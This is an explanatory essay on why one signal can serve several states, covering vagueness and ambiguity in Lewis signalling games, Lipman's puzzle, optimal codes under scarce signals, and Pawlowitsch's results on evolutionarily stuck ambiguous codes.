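# Vague and Ambiguous Signals: Why One Signal Can Serve Several States

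## What does it mean for one signal to serve several states?

A signal is ambiguous when it stands for several distinct things, and vague when there is no exact boundary to what it applies to. Natural languages are full of both. Philosophers have argued about them since antiquity, and since the late 1960s economists, linguists and biologists have also studied them with small mathematical models, in which one party knows a fact and another has to work it out from a signal. Researchers can use these models to calculate how much, if anything, is lost when one signal covers several facts, and to look for reasons why people accept any loss.

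The English word "bank" is ambiguous because it can mean the edge of a river or a firm that takes deposits. Liu (2025), in *Polysemy and Philosophy*, gives it as an example of homonymy, where two unrelated meanings happen to share one form. No particular height divides tall people from the rest, and competent speakers hesitate or disagree about whether someone of middling height is tall, but "tall" does not have two meanings that a listener must choose between.

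"Over six feet" is neither vague nor ambiguous. It covers many heights, so it is less informative than "six foot two", but every height falls clearly on one side of it or the other. Linguists call such expressions general. "Aunt", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011), is also general: it has one meaning, a parent's sister, and leaves open whether that parent is the mother or the father. People often call general expressions vague in conversation, but the economist Barton Lipman, whose puzzle about vagueness started much of the modern work, separates the two. In *Why is Language Vague?* (2025), he calls a word precise if it picks out a well-defined set, however large, and vague if it does not.

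We can recognise vague words by the sorites paradox (from *soros*, a heap), an argument that historians usually credit to the Greek philosopher Eubulides. In Lipman's version, a person ten feet tall is tall, and anyone a thousandth of an inch shorter than a tall person is also tall. Applying that rule 119,000 times leads to the conclusion that a person one inch high is tall.

"Over six feet" escapes the paradox because it stops applying at one step in the series, which makes the middle sentence false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) cautions against defining vagueness as susceptibility to the paradox. Most theorists think the argument contains a mistake, and finding it would remove the paradox but presumably leave "tall" as vague as before. Under epistemicism, a minority view, "tall" has an exact cut-off that nobody can discover. This dispute mostly doesn't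 affect the models below, because they describe how often speakers apply a word at each height, which is the same whether or not a hidden cut-off exists.

Scholars also disagree about whether vagueness is a kind of ambiguity. Kennedy, in *Ambiguity and vagueness*, treats the two as distinct sorts of uncertainty about interpretation. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science counts vagueness as a form of ambiguity, because "tall" has many candidate precise readings. But neighboring readings of "tall" differ only slightly ("taller than 185 cm", "taller than 186 cm"), whereas the two meanings of "bat" are unrelated. This difference matters more than the label, and a model can represent it only if its states have an order, as heights do.

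### Lewis's signalling game

The philosopher David Lewis introduced the basic model in his 1969 book *Convention*. He wanted to defend the idea that words get their meanings by convention. The standard objection was that a convention needs an agreement and an agreement needs a language. Bertrand Russell mocked the idea of a "parliament of hitherto speechless elders" deciding what to call a cow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) explains that Lewis's theory involves no agreement, spoken or tacit. A convention needs only a pattern of behaviour that each person has reason to keep to as long as the others do. *Convention for One* (2026) describes this as arguably still the received view among philosophers.

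In a signalling game, a sender sees a state, which is a fact the receiver does not know, and sends a signal. The receiver sees only the signal and then acts. Both get a payoff that depends on the state and the act. Lewis's example was the lantern code of the American Revolution, in which the sexton of a Boston church sees which way the British are coming and hangs one lantern or two, and Paul Revere sees the lanterns and rides to give the matching warning. The two men get the same payoff from every combination of state and act, so neither has a reason to mislead the other. Lipman also assumes this common interest when he discusses vague language. A speaker whose interests conflict with the listener's may well want to be vague, but Lipman doubts that this is the main reason languages have words like "tall".

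A pure strategy for the sender assigns one signal to each state, and a pure strategy for the receiver assigns one act to each signal. A mixed strategy leaves the choice to chance, with set probabilities. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither party would gain by changing only its own strategy.

In *Towards an ecology of vagueness*, Correia and Franke work through the smallest interesting case, with two equally likely states, two signals and two acts, and a payoff of 1 if the act fits the state and 0 if it does not. Two codes always succeed. One uses the first signal for the first state and the second signal for the second state, and the other swaps them. Nothing about the signals favours either code, so it makes sense to call the choice a convention. A Nash equilibrium does not guarantee a good code, however. If the sender always sends the first signal and the receiver always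 does the first act, they succeed only half the time, but this is still an equilibrium, because the sender gains nothing by changing signals when the receiver ignores them, and the receiver gains nothing by attending to a signal that never varies.

Strategies for larger games are easier to write as tables of probabilities. The notation here follows Pawlowitsch (2006), *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal proto-language*. It simplifies the game slightly by assuming that exactly one act is right for each state, so the receiver's act amounts to a guess at the state. Let there be $n$ states and $m$ signals. The sender matrix $P$ has a row for each state and a column for each signal, and its entry $p_{ij}$ is the probability that the sender sends signal $j$ in state $i$. The receiver matrix $Q$ has a row for each signal and a column for each state, and its entry $q_{ji}$ is the probability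 that the receiver guesses state $i$ on getting signal $j$. Each row of both matrices sums to 1. A pure strategy is a matrix with a single 1 in each row and zeros elsewhere.

State $i$ gets across if the sender sends some signal $j$ and the receiver reads $j$ as $i$, which happens with probability $\sum_j p_{ij}q_{ji}$. Adding this up over all the states gives

$$\operatorname{tr}(PQ)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}p_{ij}\,q_{ji},$$

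the trace of the product $PQ$, that is, the sum of its diagonal entries. It is the number of states the pair can expect to communicate correctly if each state comes up once. Pawlowitsch assumes that all states are equally frequent and equally important and that all signals cost the same, and then $\operatorname{tr}(PQ)/n$ is simply the rate of success.

How well can a receiver do against a given sender? For each signal, the receiver should look down that column of $P$ and guess the state with the largest entry. The best attainable total is therefore the sum of the column maxima of $P$. No entry is larger than 1 and there are $m$ columns, so the total can never exceed $m$, the number of signals. (It cannot exceed $n$ either, since no state can get across more than once.)

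### Forced and avoidable ambiguity

Take three equally likely states and two signals, A and B. The sender has two choices in each of three states, so there are $2^3=8$ pure sender mappings. Two of them give every state the same signal, and then the receiver can do no better than guess, and is right one time in three. The other six give one signal to two states and the other signal to the state left over. One of these six, with a best reply to it, is

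$$P=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad Q=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The sender uses signal A in states 1 and 2 and signal B in state 3. The receiver reads A as state 1 and B as state 3, so the pair succeeds in states 1 and 3 but never in state 2. This gives $\operatorname{tr}(PQ)=2$, a success rate of two in three. The receiver would do equally well by reading A as state 2. Each column of $P$ has a maximum of 1, so no receiver can score more than 2 with this sender. No other sender, pure or mixed, can raise that limit, because there are only two signals. With three states and two signals, at least one signal must serve more than one state.

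Signal A could be ambiguous between state 1 and state 2, or it could be general, with the single meaning "state 1 or state 2". If the game's states are just a list, nothing in the game distinguishes these two readings, and the usual term in the evolutionary models, "homonymy", covers both. They can be told apart only when the states have some structure. A signal for two neighbouring heights then looks general, like "over six feet", while a signal for rivers and finance looks ambiguous, like "bank".

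Now add a third signal. A perfect code exists, with one signal per state and a total of 3. But Pawlowitsch gives this pair as an equilibrium as well:

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0&1\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad Q=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\1&0&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

States 2 and 3 share the third signal, the second signal is unused, and the receiver would interpret it as state 1 if it arrived. The total is 2, as before, but this time the ambiguity is avoidable. Neither party can fix this alone. If the sender began to use the second signal for state 2, the receiver would guess state 1, and state 2 would still fail. If the receiver began to read the second signal as state 2, nothing would change, because the sender never sends it. The total rises only if both change. An evolving population can drift out of this particular code, but Pawlowitsch found other avoidably ambiguous codes that are neutrally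 stable, meaning that no rare alternative can drive them out.

The two codes have the same score but need different explanations. When ambiguity is forced, the parties can only choose which states to lump together, and some groupings may be much better than others if a close guess earns more than a distant one. When ambiguity is avoidable, a better code is available, and one has to explain either how the parties missed it or why the ambiguity does less harm than it seems to.

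The sharing seems avoidable for "bank", since English could easily use another word for one of the two meanings. For "tall", it is at least partly forced. Lipman points out that there are uncountably many possible heights but only finitely many words that anyone could utter in a lifetime, so some heights must share a word. This scarcity does not explain vagueness, however, because "over six feet" also covers many heights and has a sharp boundary.

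### Vagueness as a probability of use

Modellers represent vagueness in a signalling game by how the sender's probabilities change from one state to the next. Correia and Franke consider fifty states spaced evenly along a line, with two signals. In a crisp code, the probability of the first signal is 1 up to some point and 0 beyond it. In a vague code, it falls gradually, so the choice of signal is nearly certain at the two ends and uncertain in the middle.

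In 1907, before the development of game theory, the mathematician Émile Borel proposed replacing the sharp step for words like "heap" with a smooth curve. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes one way to produce such a curve, in which the threshold for "tall" varies around 180 cm in a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 5 cm. The chance that a given height passes the threshold is then about 2 per cent at 170 cm, 50 per cent at 180 cm and 84 per cent at 185 cm.

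The sender matrix does not specify how to interpret its probabilities. According to Correia and Franke, a 0.4 may mean that an individual speaker chooses at random, that 40 per cent of the population always uses the signal in that state, or just that people use it that often, whatever the cause. On the population reading, every speaker could use a word with precise boundaries, and only the community's overall usage would be vague.

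Under Lipman's broader definition, any mixed strategy of the sender is vague. Égré and Spector (2024), in *Explaining vague language*, illustrate this with three heights, 180, 185 and 190 cm, and the words "short" and "tall". A speaker who always says "short" for 180 and 185 and "tall" for 190 divides the heights into two separate groups. If the speaker instead tosses a coin to choose the word for 185, the two groups overlap there, and a listener who hears "short" can no longer tell which group the speaker has in mind.

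The matrices show that tossing the coin does not raise the pair's success rate. If the listener takes "short" to mean 180 and "tall" to mean 190, the pair succeeds two times in three with or without the coin. If the listener takes "short" to mean 185 instead, the pair still succeeds two times in three without the coin, but only one time in two with it. Lipman proved that the coin can never help when both parties want the same thing and use the best code available.

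Égré and Spector think the definition is wrong, and their counterexamples are good. A speaker might say "rhombus" for a lopsided rhombus, "rectangle" for an oblong, and either word, at random, for a square. That is a mixed strategy, but a square is clearly both a rhombus and a rectangle, not a borderline case of either. Similarly, a mathematician might choose at random between writing $x\le y$ and $y\ge x$, though neither formula is vague. So random choice between expressions is not sufficient for vagueness.

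The narrower requirement of a gradual change copes better. The mathematician's probabilities do not vary with the state at all, and on a fine scale of shapes running from rhombi through the square to oblongs, the probability of "rectangle" jumps at a single point. (With only three shapes on the scale, 0, ½ and 1 would look gradual enough, so the repair depends on having many states.)

Their deeper objection is that Lipman cannot distinguish "making vague use of a word" from "making use of a vague word". On their account, "tall" is vague because its meaning contains a threshold that nothing fixes, and it stays vague even when a speaker applies it with complete consistency. If they are right, a proof that random signalling never helps covers only vague use, so vague words may still be useful.

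Lipman accepts the description but denies that it is a fault. Lipman leans towards the view that words have no meaning apart from how people use them, while admitting to some wavering. On that view, the two phrases mean the same thing. In a postscript to the 2025 version of the paper, Lipman adds that mixed strategies were never meant to be the right definition of vagueness. They share some features with vagueness, and nothing in a standard game is closer to it.

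## What does the best code look like when there are fewer signals than states?

When there are fewer signals than states, the best way to group the states depends on what the sender and receiver lose when the receiver doesn't learn the exact state. Economists have worked out the best code for several payoff rules, and the best code under one rule can be useless under another.

Suppose a heating firm repairs boilers, and every broken boiler has exactly one of four faults, with probabilities 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The clerk who takes the call learns which fault it is but can send the engineer only one of two signals, A or B.

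### When only an exact guess pays

Suppose the engineer can carry one spare part per visit, and the visit succeeds only if the part matches the fault. The engineer will choose one part for A and one for B, so the firm can repair at most two of the four faults. It does best if these are the two most common faults, in which case 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 of its visits succeed.

The same argument covers any number of states and signals. If state $i$ has probability $\pi_i$, the success rate in terms of the sender and receiver matrices is

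$$\sum_{i}\pi_i\sum_{j}p_{ij}\,q_{ji}.$$

A receiver who makes a fixed guess for each of $m$ signals can guess at most $m$ different states, and the pair can succeed only in those states. Their probability of success is therefore at most the sum of the $m$ largest state probabilities. A receiver who mixes can't exceed this bound, because mixing averages over strategies that each obey it. The pair reaches the bound when the sender gives each of the $m$ most likely states its own signal and the receiver guesses accordingly. When all $n$ states are equally likely, the bound is $m/n$, which gives the two in three found earlier for three states and two signals.

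How the clerk signals the two rare faults makes no difference. The clerk can send A for both, B for both, or one signal for each, or toss a coin, and the engineer will still bring the part for fault 1 on getting A and the part for fault 2 on getting B. There are 16 ways to assign two signals to four faults. The 8 that separate the two common faults all reach 0.8, and the other 8 reach 0.7 at most. So this rule doesn't predict which rare states will share a signal, and A may well end up covering three faults that have nothing in common.

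*Ambiguity is Kinda Good Sometimes* (2015) counts a signal as ambiguous if it covers several states whose difference matters to the payoff. A is ambiguous because faults 1 and 3 need different parts, and it wouldn't be if they needed the same part. Under this definition, A stays ambiguous even if we call "fault 1, 3 or 4" a single state. *Convention* allows this, since Lewis noted that a state in the game can stand for a larger or smaller group of real situations.

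### When a close guess pays

Unlike a wrong part, a wrong guess at someone's height is usually still useful. A receiver who expects 182 cm and meets someone of 180 cm has lost very little. Games in which the payoff grows as the guess gets closer to the true state are called similarity games, or "sim-max games" in the papers. *Agent-based imitation dynamics can yield efficiently compressed population-level vocabularies* (Imel, Futrell and colleagues, 2026) uses one to simulate how a population's vocabulary evolves.

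*Voronoi Languages* (Jäger, Koch-Metzger and Riedel, 2009) works out the best code for a large class of these games. The states are points in a continuous region with one dimension, like height, or several, like colour. The sender has finitely many signals, the receiver answers each one with a point, and both lose more the further that point is from the true state.

Given the receiver's points, the sender should use the signal whose point is nearest to the true state. This rule alone makes each signal's region convex, with no holes, dents or separate pieces. For any two signals, the states nearer to one point than to the other all lie on one side of a straight line (a plane, in three dimensions), and a signal's region is what remains after cutting along these lines. This kind of division is called a Voronoi tessellation. An everyday example is a map that assigns every address to its nearest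 hospital.

Given the regions, the receiver should answer each signal with the point that minimises the expected loss over that signal's region. If the loss is the squared distance, that point is the average state in the region. The best code meets both conditions and uses every signal, because the parties could always split a region in two with a spare one.

Take a state that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, with squared error as the loss. With one signal the receiver learns nothing and answers 1/2, and the expected loss is 1/12, the variance of the state. With two signals, let $K$ be the boundary. The receiver's best answers are the midpoints $K/2$ and $(1+K)/2$, and the boundary has to lie halfway between them:

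$$K=\tfrac12\left(\tfrac{K}{2}+\tfrac{1+K}{2}\right)=\tfrac{K}{2}+\tfrac14,\qquad\text{so } K=\tfrac12 .$$

The receiver therefore answers 1/4 or 3/4, and the expected loss is 1/48. For $k$ signals, a region of length $\ell$ comes up with probability $\ell$ and leaves a loss of $\ell^2/12$, so it adds $\ell^3/12$ to the total. The total is smallest when all the regions have the same length, $1/k$, which leaves

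$$k\cdot\frac{1}{12k^3}=\frac{1}{12k^2}.$$

For heights spread evenly between 150 and 200 cm, the typical (root-mean-square) error is 14.4 cm for a listener who hears nothing, 7.2 cm with "short" and "tall", and 2.9 cm with five words. Two words are therefore enough to remove three quarters of the expected squared error. Zhao et al. (2025), in *Public Signaling in Markets with Information Asymmetry*, report a similar result in a different setting, where a third party sends public signals to a market. Under a mild technical condition, two signals come within a constant factor of the best possible result.

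It matters that each signal covers one unbroken stretch of the scale. Bauch (2024), in *Effects of noise on the grammar of languages*, considers a code with one signal for the middle half of the scale and another for both ends. The average state is 1/2 for both signals, so the receiver answers 1/2 either way, and the expected loss is 1/12, the same as with no communication. The receiver learns whether the state is extreme but can't use that to choose a better answer.

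With more than one dimension, the sender and receiver also have to choose which information to leave out. Jäger and colleagues spread the states evenly over a unit square and allow two signals. Cutting the square into left and right halves leaves an expected loss of 5/48, about 0.104. Of this, 1/48 comes from the horizontal position, as on the line, and 1/12 from the vertical position, because the receiver learns nothing about it. A diagonal cut gives some information about both positions but leaves a larger loss of 1/9, about 0.111, though it is still a Nash equilibrium.

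If some states are more likely than others, the boundaries move. In simulations with uneven probabilities, Jäger and colleagues found codes that divide the common states finely and use one word for a large region of rare ones. Suppose states run from 0 to 1 and the probability density rises in proportion to the state. The best boundary for two signals is at about 0.618, so the "low" signal covers 62 per cent of the scale, although the sender uses it only 38 per cent of the time.

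Rodriguez extends the convexity result to several senders, each with a limited language, under a condition on their preferences. All of these results assume common interest. In a case from *No Extra Signals Needed* (2026), the sender gets a payoff only if the receiver's estimate is either a value just above 1/4 or a value just below 3/4. No single boundary produces both estimates. The sender does best by using one signal for states from slightly above 0 to slightly above 1/2, and the other signal for the states on either side.

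### When the receiver has to search

Now let the boiler engineer carry every part. A visit always succeeds, but the engineer has to check for each fault that the signal covers, and the firm wants to keep the checking short. This is close to the model of Crémer, Garicano and Prat (2006), in *Language and the Theory of the Firm*, who study the technical languages of organisations. A salesman describes a customer's problem to an engineer using one of $K$ words. The engineer then finds the exact problem, at a cost $d(n)$ that rises with the number $n$ of problems the word covers. If word $k$ covers $n_k$ problems and comes up with probability $p_k$, the expected cost is

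$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\,d(n_k).$$

Suppose the goal is to minimize the average number of faults the engineer has to check. If A means fault 1 and B means any of the other three, the average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8. If each signal covers two faults, the average is 2. So the clerk should use a narrow signal for the common fault and a broad one for the three rare faults.

Crémer and colleagues prove that broader signals always cover rarer states in the best code. If B means fault 2 alone and A covers the other three, the cost is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6. Swapping faults 1 and 2 leaves each signal covering as many faults as before but gives the more common fault the narrow signal, which saves (3 − 1) × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.8. A code that can be improved this way isn't the best one. If each extra state on a signal adds at least as much cost as the one before, then broad signals are also used less often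 than narrow ones, except in cases where the states don't divide neatly among the signals.

They also show that the expected search gets shorter as the probabilities become more unequal. With three states, two words, and a probability $p>1/3$ for the most common state (the other two being equally likely), the expected search covers $2-p$ states.

Crémer and colleagues describe this as precise words for frequent events and vague words for unusual ones. But even the broad words are precise by Lipman's definition.

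The result depends on the engineer checking everything the word covers. *Codes in Organizations* (Crémer, Garicano and Prat 2005), an earlier version of the paper, gives an example in which a craftsman hears a rough description of a door knob and takes every fixture that fits it to the client's house. But the boiler engineer could check for the likeliest fault first and stop once the fault is found. The code that gives fault 1 its own signal would then take 1.3 checks on average, compared with 1.2 for a code with faults 1 and 3 under A and faults 2 and 4 under B. The even split does better because the aim is now to keep the two common faults apart, as it was when only an exact guess counted. Crémer and colleagues accept that their cost function fits some kinds of search better than others, but reply that searching everything is close to optimal when search takes little effort compared with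 the value of a better fit.

Sobel (2016), in *Broad Terms and Organizational Codes*, raises the more serious objection that nothing in the search model requires a word to cover *similar* states. The model's best codes group states of similar frequency, and Crémer and colleagues have to assume that words for ordered things, such as colours, cover neighbouring ones. Suppose that 95 per cent of the probability lies in two strips at the ends of a scale from 0 to 1, each 0.05 wide, and that the effort of searching a region equals its length. A code with one signal for both ends and one for the middle requires an average search effort of 0.14, whereas no code with a single boundary requires less than 0.5. The same kind of code achieved nothing in the similarity game. If the receiver has to guess the state and the loss is the squared error, it leaves an expected loss of about 0.22, compared with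 about 0.004 for a code with a boundary in the middle.

In Sobel's own model, the engineer never learns the exact state and has to act on the word alone, with a loss that depends on the act and the state. Sobel proves that the best code then groups neighbouring states, provided the loss satisfies a standard condition (roughly, if a higher act is better in one state, it is also better in every higher state). However, frequent states no longer always get narrow words. In one example, the state is uniform on [0,1] and the ideal act is the state plus a half, but no act can exceed 1. Every state above 1/2 then has the same best act, so distinguishing between those states doesn't reduce the loss. The best boundary is at 1/3, which makes the upper word twice as broad as the lower one even though all states are equally likely. Rarer states get broader words if the density rises or falls steadily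 along the scale and the loss is symmetric and depends only on the distance between act and state.

I think Sobel's account fits ordinary words better. Colour terms group similar colours in many languages, and Sobel knows of no study that ties this pattern to how often each colour comes up. The search model seems better suited to technical codes, where someone has to go through a list of candidates.

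### Why signals are scarce

All of these models fix the number of signals in advance. Lipman did so because there are infinitely many heights but only finitely many usable words. Jäger and colleagues make the same point about sensations, which combine shape, size, colour and temperature. This limit rules out a perfect code, but it doesn't explain why speakers settle for "short" and "tall" when they could say "183.4 centimetres".

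Limited memory is a better reason for having fewer signals than states. Crémer and colleagues assume that each person can learn only $K$ words, and this limit does more harm when people in different jobs have to share the same words. Suppose a second department of the heating firm sees the same four faults with the probabilities reversed. With its own code, each department would need 1.8 checks on average. The best shared code is the best code for the average probabilities, 0.35, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.35, and it needs 2.

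But separate codes have their own dangers. In 1994 two US Air Force fighters shot down two Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing everyone on board. Crémer and colleagues list several misunderstandings behind the accident, including that the Air Force counted helicopters as "aircraft" but Army pilots did not.

Signals may also take effort to learn or send. In the game on [0,1], suppose each signal adds 0.01 to the loss. A third signal improves accuracy enough to cut the loss by about 0.012, which outweighs the added 0.01, but a fourth cuts it by only 0.004. The best code therefore has three signals, even if more are available. *Ambiguity is Kinda Good Sometimes* uses penalties like these to explain ambiguity in similarity games, and *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes a similar trade-off between a language that is easy to hold in mind and one that conveys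 thoughts reliably.

Signals can also be scarce because the receiver has limited attention. Lipnowski and Ravid (2026), in *Communicating about Endogenous Issues*, describe a manager who knows the ideal budgets for two products and an owner who has time to understand only one figure. The figure can be as exact as the manager likes, though it can cover only one topic. Both want the ideal budgets, but they weigh errors differently. Suppose the two ideal budgets vary independently and in the same way, and the manager mainly wants to get the total right. In equilibrium, the manager can report either the total or the difference, but not the first product's ideal budget, even if the owner cares about almost nothing else.

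*Simple Communication* (Bizzotto and Hancart, 2025) studies an expert who has to summarize a state with several dimensions in a single score. Even though the expert and the decision-maker have identical payoffs, they do worse in equilibrium than they would if the expert could commit to a scoring rule in advance. In Jäger and colleagues' game, by contrast, the best code is always an equilibrium.

### Scarcity leaves boundaries sharp

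A shortage of signals leads to ambiguity when the states are unrelated, as in the boiler example, and to general signals such as "over 175 cm" when the states lie on a scale. In either case, the sender has no reason to make the boundary between two signals vague.

In the "short" and "tall" example, with heights spread evenly between 150 and 200 cm, the best boundary is 175 cm, and a listener should guess 162.5 cm for "short" and 187.5 cm for "tall". If the speaker instead tosses a coin to choose the word for anyone between 170 and 180 cm, the listener's best guesses move to 163 and 187 cm, and the expected squared error rises from 52 to 64 square centimetres, nearly a quarter more.

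Jäger and colleagues prove that every randomised code in their game is strictly worse than some code that doesn't randomise, in line with Lipman's theorem. Randomising doesn't help with the boilers either. If the engineer can carry only one part, it makes no difference whether the clerk tosses a coin to choose the signal for a rare fault. If the engineer has to check everything a signal covers, a coin toss for fault 2 puts that fault under both signals and raises the average number of checks from 1.8 to 2.3. So if "tall" were simply the best use of a scarce word, English speakers would agree on a height at which it starts to apply.

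## Why can evolution get stuck with an ambiguous code?

In 1999 Martin Nowak and David Krakauer simulated a population that began with no language. Each individual had a sender matrix and a receiver matrix of random probabilities. In every round, each individual communicated with every other as both sender and receiver, and the number of copies it left of its matrices depended on how its payoff compared with the average. As Pawlowitsch describes the results, specific signals came to stand for specific states, and the population settled on one shared code. Although there were as many signals as states, two states shared a signal in this code and another signal went unused. Nowak and Krakauer conjectured that codes like this "can be evolutionarily stable".

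The simulation seemed to contradict Wärneryd's 1993 theorem that only one-to-one codes are evolutionarily stable when there are as many signals as states. Trapa and Nowak proved the same result in 2000 for codes with mixed strategies. Pawlowitsch showed that the theorem and the simulation can both be right, because a population can stay at a code that is not evolutionarily stable in the strict sense.

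### Evolutionary and neutral stability

In these models everyone is the sender half the time and the receiver the other half, so a strategy is a pair of matrices, $L=(P,Q)$. When a user of $L$ meets a user of another strategy $M=(P',Q')$, each of them gets

$$F(L,M)=\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}(PQ')+\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}(P'Q),$$

which is the number of states they can expect to get across to each other, averaged over the two directions.

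Suppose nearly everyone uses $L$ and a few mutants use $M$. The mutants almost always meet users of $L$, so they die out if $F(M,L)$ is less than $F(L,L)$. If the two are equal, the rare meetings with other mutants determine whether selection favours $M$. $L$ is evolutionarily stable if no mutant does better against $L$ than $L$ does, and if every mutant that ties has $F(M,M)<F(L,M)$. Neutral stability relaxes the second condition to $F(M,M)\le F(L,M)$. A tying mutant may then persist, and may even spread by chance, but selection never favours it.

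The two parties to a meeting always get the same payoff, so $F(L,M)=F(M,L)$. If a mutant $M$ communicates with the residents $L$ as well as they communicate among themselves, both payoffs equal $F(L,L)$. This makes neutral stability easy to check, because we can look at every such mutant and see whether any communicate better with each other than the residents do.

An ambiguous code fails the strict test because some mutants do as well as the residents. If two equally common states share a signal, the receiver does equally well by guessing either one. A mutant that differs from the residents only in this guess gets the same payoff as they do from everybody, so the residents can't drive it out. But the mutant has no advantage either, which is why the population can keep its ambiguous code.

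Pawlowitsch (2005), in *How much ambiguity can persist?*, set out to find exactly which codes are neutrally stable. The published version of the result is *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal signaling system* (Pawlowitsch, 2008). A Nash strategy $(P,Q)$ is one in which each matrix is a best reply to the other, and it is neutrally stable if and only if

- at least one of the two matrices has no column made up entirely of zeros, and
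- neither matrix has a column whose largest entry appears more than once and lies strictly between 0 and 1.

A zero column in $P$ means that nobody sends that signal, and a zero column in $Q$ means that nobody infers that state. If a code has both, mutants can use the unused signal for the state nobody infers. They lose nothing when they talk to residents, and they communicate one more state when they talk to each other. The first condition therefore rules out codes with both.

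The second condition rules out codes in which several states share several signals. Take

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0.3&0.7&0\\0.3&0.7&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad Q=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4&0\\0.6&0.4&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

If states 1 and 2 both use signals 1 and 2, and the code scores 2 out of 3 in total, mutants can replace it. Mutants who use signal 1 only for state 1, signal 2 only for state 2 and signal 3 only for state 3 also score 2 with the residents, but they score 3 with each other, so they take over.

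This allows a good deal of ambiguity. Several states can share a signal as long as no other signal works for any of them, and several signals can stand for one state as long as receivers never interpret them as any other state.

### A code that no mutant can displace

Pawlowitsch's main example has three equally common states and three signals:

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}1-x&x&0\\0&0&1\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad Q=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\1&0&0\\0&1-y&y\end{pmatrix},$$

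with $x$ and $y$ strictly between 0 and 1. Signals 1 and 2 are synonyms for state 1. Signal 3 serves both state 2 and state 3, and receivers who get it guess state 3 with probability $y$. State 1 always gets across, state 2 does so with probability $1-y$ and state 3 with probability $y$, so the total is 2 whatever the values of $x$ and $y$.

Neither matrix has a zero column. Only the third column of $P$ and the first column of $Q$ have a shared maximum, and in both it is 1, which the theorem allows. The code is therefore neutrally stable.

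A mutant that does as well with the residents as they do with each other has to send signal 1 or 2 in state 1 and signal 3 in the other two states, because residents would misunderstand anything else. As a receiver, it has to interpret signals 1 and 2 as state 1 and signal 3 as state 2 or 3. It can therefore differ from the residents only in its values of $x$ and $y$, and every such mutant scores 2 with its own kind.

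A mutant with a one-to-one code does worse than the residents while it is rare. Suppose $x$ and $y$ are both ½, and the mutant uses signal 1 for state 1, signal 2 for state 2 and signal 3 for state 3. As a sender, it always communicates state 1 successfully, never state 2, and state 3 half the time. As a receiver, it understands state 1 half the time, never state 2, and always state 3. It scores 1.5 with the residents, who score 2 among themselves, and it outscores them on average only if mutants make up more than a quarter of the population.

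The randomness in this code can come from differences between speakers, even if each speaker always uses the same signal for a given state. If 30 per cent of speakers always use signal 2 for state 1 and the rest always use signal 1, then $x$ is 0.3 for the population as a whole. Wärneryd considered only pure strategies, and among those only the one-to-one codes are even neutrally stable. But a population whose members use different pure strategies has a mixed strategy on average.

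In *Signals*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms pictures the stuck codes as a square, with $x$ plotted against $y$. At each corner everyone behaves alike, one signal is unused and one state is never inferred, so a few one-to-one mutants of the right kind can take over. But in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, Skyrms points out that each corner is vulnerable to a different one-to-one code, which does badly against the residents of the other corners. In the middle of the square, a mutant meets all these kinds of residents and does badly overall. The ambiguous code survives there because its users differ in details that don't affect their own success.

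### How drift lets a better code in

Since $x$ and $y$ don't affect the payoff, selection doesn't hold them in place. In a finite population, they drift as some individuals happen to leave more copies than others. With $x=0.1$ and $y=0.9$, the best-placed one-to-one mutants need only about one twelfth of the population to overtake the residents. If signal 2 disappears from use ($x=0$) and receivers stop inferring state 2 ($y=1$), the best-placed mutants need no minimum share. This is the avoidably ambiguous code from the first section. A mutant that uses signal 2 for state 2, and understands it that way, scores 2 with the residents, just as they do with each other. Once there are two such mutants, they score 3 with each other.

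The population can also escape the ambiguous code if signal 2 disappears while receivers still guess state 2 some of the time when they get signal 3. Since nobody sends signal 2, selection no longer acts on how receivers would interpret it, and some may come to read it as state 2. Once their share exceeds $1-y$, a sender in state 2 does better with signal 2 than with signal 3. The ambiguity of signal 3 is therefore most secure while senders still use signal 2 as a synonym, because that keeps receivers reading signal 2 as state 1.

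This makes the code a doubtful model for "bank". English speakers who wanted a separate word for one of its meanings could coin a new one, with no established meaning to interfere. A more likely reason they don't is that the rest of the sentence usually makes the meaning clear.

Pawlowitsch (2007), in *Finite populations choose an optimal language*, calculates how often a single mutant takes over a population of $N$ individuals. At each step one individual, chosen with probability proportional to its fitness, leaves a copy, and the copy replaces a random member of the population. A mutant with no effect on fitness takes over with probability $1/N$. If communication has only a small effect on fitness, and there are at least three individuals, a mutant $M$ has a better chance than this whenever

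$$F(M,M)+F(M,L)>2F(L,L).$$

For the one-to-one mutant above, the left side is $3+1.5$ and the right side is 4. The mutant therefore has a better-than-neutral chance of taking over, even though it starts at a disadvantage. Pawlowitsch proves that one-to-one codes are the only codes that no mutant can replace with probability above $1/N$.

The assumption that communication has a small effect matters a lot here. If fitness depends only on communication, the exact formula that Pawlowitsch uses gives the mutant a 10.8 per cent chance of taking over a population of 10, compared with 10 per cent for a neutral mutant. In a population of 100, its chance is only about 0.12 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for a neutral mutant. When selection is strong and there are many residents, a mutant rarely survives its early losses, so a large population may have to wait for $x$ and $y$ to drift towards a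 corner.

### When there are fewer signals than states

The ambiguity so far has been avoidable, but with three equally common states and only two signals, some is unavoidable. The code from the first section that uses signal A for states 1 and 2 and signal B for state 3 earns the highest payoff possible with two signals, so no mutants could do better with each other and the code is neutrally stable. But it isn't evolutionarily stable, because receivers can read A as state 1 or as state 2, in any proportion, without changing the payoff. No code is evolutionarily stable when equally common states outnumber signals, because there is always a shared signal that receivers can interpret in more than one way, so the strict test can't distinguish good codes from bad ones here.

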